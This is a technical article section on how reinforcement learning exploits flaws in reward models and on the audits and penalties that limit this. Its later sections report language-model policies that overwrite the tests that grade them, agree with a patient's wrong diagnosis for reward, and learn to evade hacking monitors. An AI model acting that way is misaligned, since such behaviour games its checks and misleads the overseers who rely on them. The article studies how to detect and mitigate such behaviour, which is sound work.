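One reward model ranked "homosexuals" second from last as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, below "jihadists" and almost every fragment of code. The researchers suspect that the training data mentioned such groups mostly in rejected responses. A few tokens scored highly as both the best thing ever and the worst, including "depends" and "sonder" (the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own). For the question about the worst thing, eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers allowed for whether the words were positive or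 negative.

A complete search is impossible for longer responses, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L responses of length L. The table is based on a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a program that scores 10,000 responses per second.

| Length of response | Number of responses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 16 billion | 19 days |
| 3 tokens | 2 quadrillion | 6,600 years |
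| 200 tokens | about 10^1021 | — |

For sequences of several tokens, Christian and colleagues switched to an optimizer that repeatedly replaces tokens to improve the score. This search can find high-scoring text, but it may miss text that scores higher.

The one-token search would probably have exposed the Qwen judge's flaw, because some of the empty answers described earlier were single tokens. It could not reveal that a reward model overrates padding, flattery or a repeated prompt, since these need more than one token. The search is also exhaustive only for the prompts tested.

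### Responses from stronger models

As training improves a policy, the reward model has to rank responses that are better than most of those it learned from. An off-policy probe can test this beforehand with responses from a stronger model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why errors among high-scoring responses matter most. By the end-point formula, training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If the starting policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top tenth of them ends up with this share of the probability:

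(e^(1/β) − e^(0.9/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1)

| β | KL divergence from the start | Share of the top tenth | Share of the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 0.008% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.995% | practically 0% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated that if the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the policy still looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its quality collapses as the divergence grows. If the proxy instead ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy soon comes close to the best possible result.

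The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and also judged true quality. The rubrics' rankings agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from the starting policy but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. Ties counted as errors, and a rubric can easily give two good answers the same score.

GPT-4.1 separated such answers by comparing high-scoring responses from strong models and adding criteria on which the responses differed. In one medical example, two responses tied at 18 out of 20, then scored 25 and 22 out of 27 after revisions that included a new criterion about urgent imaging. Four such comparisons per prompt raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 31.4%, and to 34.4%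 when the comparisons drew on 16 different models. Overoptimisation also began later. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show how people would rate the improvement.

An ordinary reward model benefited less from strong responses. When it learned only from pairs of responses written by a stronger model, the resulting policy won 22.4% of comparisons, against 26.8% when it learned from the policy's own responses. Learning from both raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve results on a medical benchmark with expert criteria. The researchers suspect the reward model had learned superficial features of the strong responses. They note that other teams have successfully trained reward models on such data, but with up to 20 million examples instead of several thousand.

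A dangerous flaw gives a high proxy reward to a bad response, but this probe uses strong responses, which have a high true reward. For example, a strong model explaining why the sky is blue will not fill a page with the word "Rayleigh", even if the reward model would score that page highly. The probe therefore mainly tests whether the reward model can tell good answers from excellent ones. The theory also assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a reward model that overrates only some bad responses.

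### Best-of-N as a preview of training

Without any training, a developer can use best-of-N sampling to get responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers usually measure how far this selection moves the policy by the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the unchanged model's, which earlier sections gave without a derivation.

Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response, and assume that no two responses tie. For a randomly sampled response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a value below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N. The derivative of this, N u^(N−1), is the factor by which selection changes the probability of a response at that position. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

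KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of N samples, ln u averages −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an exact value. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when samples are unlikely to repeat, as with long responses.

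A developer who uses best-of-N as an audit should read the winning responses as well as plot their average scores. In the earlier example with 500 problems, a flaw that affects one response in 100,000 would barely change the curves. But if the reward model scored the flawed responses highest, a person who read all 500 winners would have a good chance of noticing them.

The preview is much weaker for rarer flaws. The factor N u^(N−1) is never greater than N, so best-of-1,000 makes no response more than 1,000 times as likely. If policy A writes a page of "Rayleigh" once in a billion responses, best-of-1,000 returns one about once in a million tries. Returning such a page 10% of the time would require an N of about 105 million.

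Training can go further than best-of-N because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have changed. If each of eight updates made the page ten times as likely, its frequency would rise from one in a billion to one in ten. Best-of-N always samples from the same model, so its selections don't build on one another.

Training can also reach the flaw at a smaller KL divergence than the preview. If policy A moved 10% of its probability to the page and kept the proportions of its other responses the same, its divergence from its starting distribution would be only about 1.75. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 yet almost never returns the page. KL divergence measures how much a distribution has changed, but not which responses have gained probability. A developer therefore can't assume that a preview covers every flaw that training could reach within the same divergence.

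Longer training runs can also go further than the best-of-N preview. In the invented reinforcement learning example, the gold score peaked at a divergence of about 16, which best-of-N would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to sample

Even when a behavior is too rare to appear in a sample, the model's probabilities may show how likely it is. A developer can calculate the probability that a language model gives a particular answer, even if it would do so only once in a trillion tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict model behavior across many more queries than they had tested.

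For each query, they calculated the probability of a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They examined the ten queries with the highest probabilities. They assumed that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, where p is the highest probability expected among n queries. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln p by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the table's invented figures.

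| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest probability of the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings for this task, it was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Because each forecast relies on only ten values, a few unusual queries can shift it considerably. The method also assumes the later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

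Jones and colleagues forecast the behavior of language models, but their method could also be applied to dormant flaws in reward models. Suppose another probe has shown that a reward model overrates programs with the comment "good" after every line. A developer could take 1,000 programming prompts and calculate how likely the starting policy is to write that comment after the first line. The developer could then extrapolate to the 100,000 prompts of a full run to estimate whether some prompt is likely to make the comment fairly common. Such prompts matter because a flaw that is very rare on average can still surface early if it is concentrated on a few of them.

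Such a forecast would apply only to the starting policy. Once training reinforces the comment, or anything that tends to accompany it, the measured probabilities are out of date. The developer also has to know which behavior to measure, so forecasting can help estimate when a known flaw will surface but can't find unknown flaws.

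## What limits the damage from flaws that audits miss?

Even careful testing will miss some flaws in a reward model, but developers can still limit the harm during training. They can keep the policy away from responses with unreliable scores, or notice an exploit early and change the reward.

### When a KL penalty fails

Under the end-point formula, a KL penalty holds back a flaw only if the flaw's lead in score is below about β × ln(1/p), where p is the flaw's starting probability. The penalty's protection therefore depends on how quickly reward errors become rarer as they get larger.

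Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number s,

e^(sx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows

This means that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. In that case, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL cost, while the true reward stays about where it started. To construct one, choose a large threshold t and move a share c/t of the probability to responses with errors above t. This adds about c points or more to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is at most about

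(c/t) × ln(1 / P(error > t))

The table uses c = 10 and two invented error distributions. In the light-tailed one, P(error > t) is e^(−t). In the heavy-tailed one, it is 1/t³.

| Share of responses moved | Their errors exceed | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

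In the last row, one response in 100,000 accounts for the whole ten-point gain, and the heavy-tailed policy incurs almost no penalty for it. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on how the run goes.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided that response quality has no upper limit.

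Kwa and colleagues also looked at real reward models. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, while the chatbot's average was 0.33. The chatbot's probability of writing that sequence was about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, best-of-N could choose among about 1.7 million responses.

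This is reassuring about moderately rare errors, but a sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss the rarest ones.

Light tails alone also don't guarantee a good outcome. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality. Suppose a reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, and those errors average to zero. The highest scores can then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, even though excellent responses exist.

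### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which for a single response per prompt is

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the current one. Squaring the new probability makes a large increase in a rare response very expensive.

| Change in one response's share | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
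|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| From one in a million to 10% | 1.06 | about 10,000 |

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and true rewards correlate on the starting policy's behavior. The two can differ by any amount on behavior that the starting policy almost never shows, so the theory covers dormant flaws. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker. In tests on traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and language model training, the chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of strength.

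A later approach to the heavy-tail problem uses the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences that includes KL as a limiting case. Its order, a number above 1, sets how heavily it penalizes large increases in probability. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the rise in proxy reward. In the invented heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 divergence grows from 9.2 to 18.4 between the first row and the last, while the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero.

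In one experiment, researchers raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. With the eighth power, a score that was twice as high as another becomes 256 times as high. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The transformation keeps every ranking the same, so an accuracy test could not have distinguished the harmless version of this reward model from the harmful one.

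The researchers deliberately made the tails heavy because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also used the same β throughout, and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for any given policy, so some of the added stability may simply come from a stronger penalty. Both alternatives penalize a rare excellent response as much as a rare flaw.

### Staying within the reward model's data

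The penalties so far measure distance from the starting policy, but the reward model's scores are most reliable near its training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to keep the policy near that data instead. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training responses. During reinforcement learning, the method gives the lowest possible value to any token with zero predicted probability and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. A network gives every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a cutoff below which a token counts as impossible.

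Dai and colleagues tested whether the rule identifies unreliable scores by comparing responses collected during training with responses from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during ordinary training.

The method avoided overoptimisation with three sizes of proxy reward model, even at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline. The proxy was still wrong about nearly a quarter of the supported pairs. The rule would probably block a page of "Rayleigh" repeated, since the training responses are unlikely to repeat a word that way. It would do little about OpenAI's goblins, because creature metaphors use ordinary words in an ordinary order. Unfamiliar prompts are another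 gap, since the data may contain no reliable response to them.

### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can identify an unreliable score. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed two ways of using an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies both to invented scores from four reward models, using 0.5 as the multiple.

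| Response | Four scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 7, 7, 6, 7 | 6.75 | 6 | 6.66 |
| Page of "Rayleigh" that one model overrates | 10, 3, 2, 4 | 4.75 | 2 | −0.09 |
| Page of "Rayleigh" that all four overrate | 10, 9, 10, 9 | 9.50 | 9 | 9.38 |

Either rule removes a flaw that only one of the four models has, but doesn't help if they all share it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded later in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models can share errors. Dai and colleagues tested both rules with four reward models and found that most of their baseline methods, including the ensembles, still overoptimised.

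Even a few shared errors can undo most of the benefit of using several reward models. Suppose each of four models overrates 5% of unusual responses. If their errors are independent, all four overrate only one unusual response in 160,000. If a fifth of each model's errors have a common cause, all four overrate at least one in 100. Training reinforces whatever still scores highly, so the policy will tend to move towards those responses.

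McKinney and colleagues had more success averaging five reward networks in a small grid, where the false peaks differed between networks. Reward models for language are less likely to have different false peaks if they share training data or a pretrained model, and Adv-RM has the same weakness.

### Editing out a known bias

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates length or flattery can try to remove the bias without retraining. BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changes only the last layer, which computes the score as w · h plus a constant. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the response inside the model, and w is a list of weights. The method finds a direction C in which h tends to change as the attribute becomes stronger, then replaces w with

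w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ = 1, movement along C no longer changes the score. With λ = 0.5, it changes the score half as much.

Liu and colleagues found these directions using natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of the same answer. They covered seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For each, they chose the λ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. For a new data set, the program chooses up to four edits by checking which attributes influence the scores, without needing new preference labels.

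Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on comparisons where style is misleading, and by 8.3 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. However, 50.8% is about the accuracy of random guessing. Removing a bias toward style doesn't enable a reward model to identify the better answer.

The edits also helped in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote 274 words per response before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 with the edited one. A separate judge model rated the quality of its responses 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. A Llama policy also became less wordy and less sycophantic, with no change in quality.

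Such an edit could also stop a visible bias, such as a preference for length, from leading training to a dormant flaw. But the developer has to name the attribute first, and the same attribute may correspond to a different internal direction in very unusual text.

### Early warnings and fresh labels

The Evaluator Stress Test, from *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks for signs of an exploit during training. It makes controlled changes to a response and tests whether the score depends on the response's content or on an exploitable feature such as format. A separate check confirms that the changes preserve the meaning.

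| Setting | Cases labelled by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

In the language model experiments, warning signs appeared before quality declined, and acting on them raised the share of comparisons that people judged in the model's favor by 8.3 percentage points. In the other environments, acting on the warnings reduced reward hacking by 54.6%.

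Precision would be much lower early in a run, when exploits are rare. If half of the 1,200 language model cases were exploits, the figures imply that the test wrongly flags about 27% of responses that aren't exploits. At that rate, if only 1% of responses were exploits, about 97 of every 100 warnings would be false. A change in the rate of warnings would be more useful than any single warning. If exploits grew from 1% to 10% of responses, the share flagged would rise from about 28% to 32%, which a developer could detect over a few batches of 512.

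After a warning, developers can collect new labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their original Atari agents. The new labels have to arrive quickly. Suppose a flaw affects one response in 10,000 just after a round of labelling, and its odds then grow by about 10% per step, as in the earlier example where similar responses helped it spread. After 50 steps, it would affect 1.5% of responses, and annotators who read 500 would almost certainly see it. After 100 steps, it would affect 69%.

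Annotators also have to recognise the response as bad. A round of labels does not fix a flaw that annotators share with the reward model, or a habit that looks harmless in any one response.

### Penalising an exploit once it appears

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and act on the rollouts that exploit it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) compared penalties for detected hacks with inoculation prompting, using Qwen3-4B in two environments. In one, the model could overwrite the tests that graded its programs. In the other, it earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Inoculation prompting tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to connect the behavior with the instruction and not show it otherwise.

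The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. But results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors made the penalties less reliable.

*Countdown-Code* made a similar comparison on its number puzzles. Penalties and inoculation prompting each brought cheating below 20%. Prompting worked faster, but it also reduced the true reward early on, and the true reward only partly recovered. With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving. Removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero.

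Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each experiment ten times in similar environments, plus one where the model wrote biographies and could invent facts. Policies often learned to evade the monitors. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training, much as it is for reward models.

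Whether a penalty for cheating works can depend on how often the model solves problems honestly. In one programming experiment, a correct program earned 3 points, any program that ran earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and errs at random. Overwriting the tests then earns 3.5 points but draws the penalty 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. If the model solves 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average after penalties for false alarms. At a success rate of 20%, an honest attempt would also earn only 0.8, and the penalty would no longer favor honesty.

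This fits the finding that easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems learned to overwrite the tests, compared with six of ten on easy ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy problems, and doubling the length of those runs changed little.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which removes flagged rollouts from training instead of penalising them. Screening helped when the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal state, but not when it was a language model judge. In the medical task, the best combination of changes reduced hacking to the level seen without a loophole, with little loss of performance. In the biography task, a judge suppressed the invented facts, while a probe barely reduced them. No method in the study removed hacking completely without losing some performance.

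A penalty also works best while the exploit is still uncommon. If all 16 rollouts in a group use it and each loses 3 points, the group average also falls by 3, so the advantages don't change and the penalty doesn't discourage the exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changes the advantages of suspected hacks directly. Without any intervention, one of its models cheated 99.9% of the time. Changing the advantages substantially reduced cheating in two Qwen models and restored their programming ability.

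### Writing new penalties during training

All of these interventions need some way to recognise the exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a language model to discover exploits as training proceeds. Their method, Dynalize, gives each response the reward

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that apply

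Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses with positive advantages. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit that appears in at least two groups. Another check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model then applies the whole list to every rollout. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled rollouts trigger it. The search runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

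Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, each for 200 steps of 512 rollouts. One task was replying to people in counselling conversations, with a reward model trained on annotations by clinical psychologists. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The researchers measured the true quality of the counselling with MindEval, a test that uses simulated patients (scored from 1 to 6), and of the stories with EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored from 0 to 100).

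| Training reward | MindEval, peak | MindEval, end | EQ-Bench, peak | EQ-Bench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the model's scores kept rising while the test results declined. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the private reasoning before each story, which the reward model never scored. At first, 1% of these reasoning texts mentioned the online forum the prompts came from, but this rose to 59%.

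Dynalize produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Some were for wording and others for content, such as several questions in one reply or a villain who changes sides after a short speech. By the end, counselling replies triggered an average of more than four of the 20 penalties without Dynalize and fewer than two with it. The largest gain on MindEval was in how natural and unformulaic the replies sounded.

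The same language model wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favored Dynalize. Two other judge models rated the same conversations, and their ratings showed a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize. But each result comes from a single training run. The same pattern of decline without Dynalize appeared in a version where the policy talked with a simulated patient over several turns.

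Dynalize can't prevent a flaw from surfacing, because it reacts only to habits that already appear in the rollouts. A habit that affects 1% of responses at random has about a 4% chance of showing up in two groups among the 32 rollouts, compared with about 84% for a habit that affects 10%. Replies opening with "Okay" became more common under Dynalize too, until a penalty covered them. A fixed deduction of 0.5 points may also be too small if the reward model overrates a habit by more than that, which might be why some of the most common habits persisted at low rates.

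### Why was the retrained reward model hacked again?

A Dynalize run produces a list of exploits and many examples of each. Baldo and colleagues used these to test whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalties and was in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these comparisons to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

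When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize, run with the new reward model, found 15 exploits, most of them new, including one-word goodbyes such as "Night." and questions about how an exercise had felt when the person had not yet tried it. A few earlier behaviors also returned, such as asking several questions at once. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not reveal that the new model was just as easy to exploit.

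Adversarial retraining seemed to work better, since two rounds of Adv-RM stopped the original attack and delayed the policy's decline. This conflicts less than it seems to with Baldo and colleagues' test, which shows only that a decline still happened after one round of repair.

The kind of error probably matters too. Adv-RM's examples include gibberish and text without punctuation, which a second reward model scores very low. Learning to reject such text can correct the scores of many bad responses at once. The counselling exploits were mild faults in otherwise reasonable replies, so removing one left many similar ways to gain a little reward. While the old exploits earned high reward, training was also less likely to find the others, which could have stayed dormant until the old ones were fixed.

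The repair may have created some of the new flaws. Many of the original penalties concerned padding and long explanations, so the new pairs could have taught the reward model to overrate very short replies. These pairs also made up a third of the training data, and Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made policies worse. The original reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so its remaining biases could have passed to the new one. New human judgements might have prevented this, but the experiment didn't include any.

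No experiment has separated these explanations by applying both methods to the same reward model. But some of the habits that Dynalize found would be hard to remove with any kind of retraining. For example, more than half of the replies began with "Okay". This is harmless in a single reply, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition.
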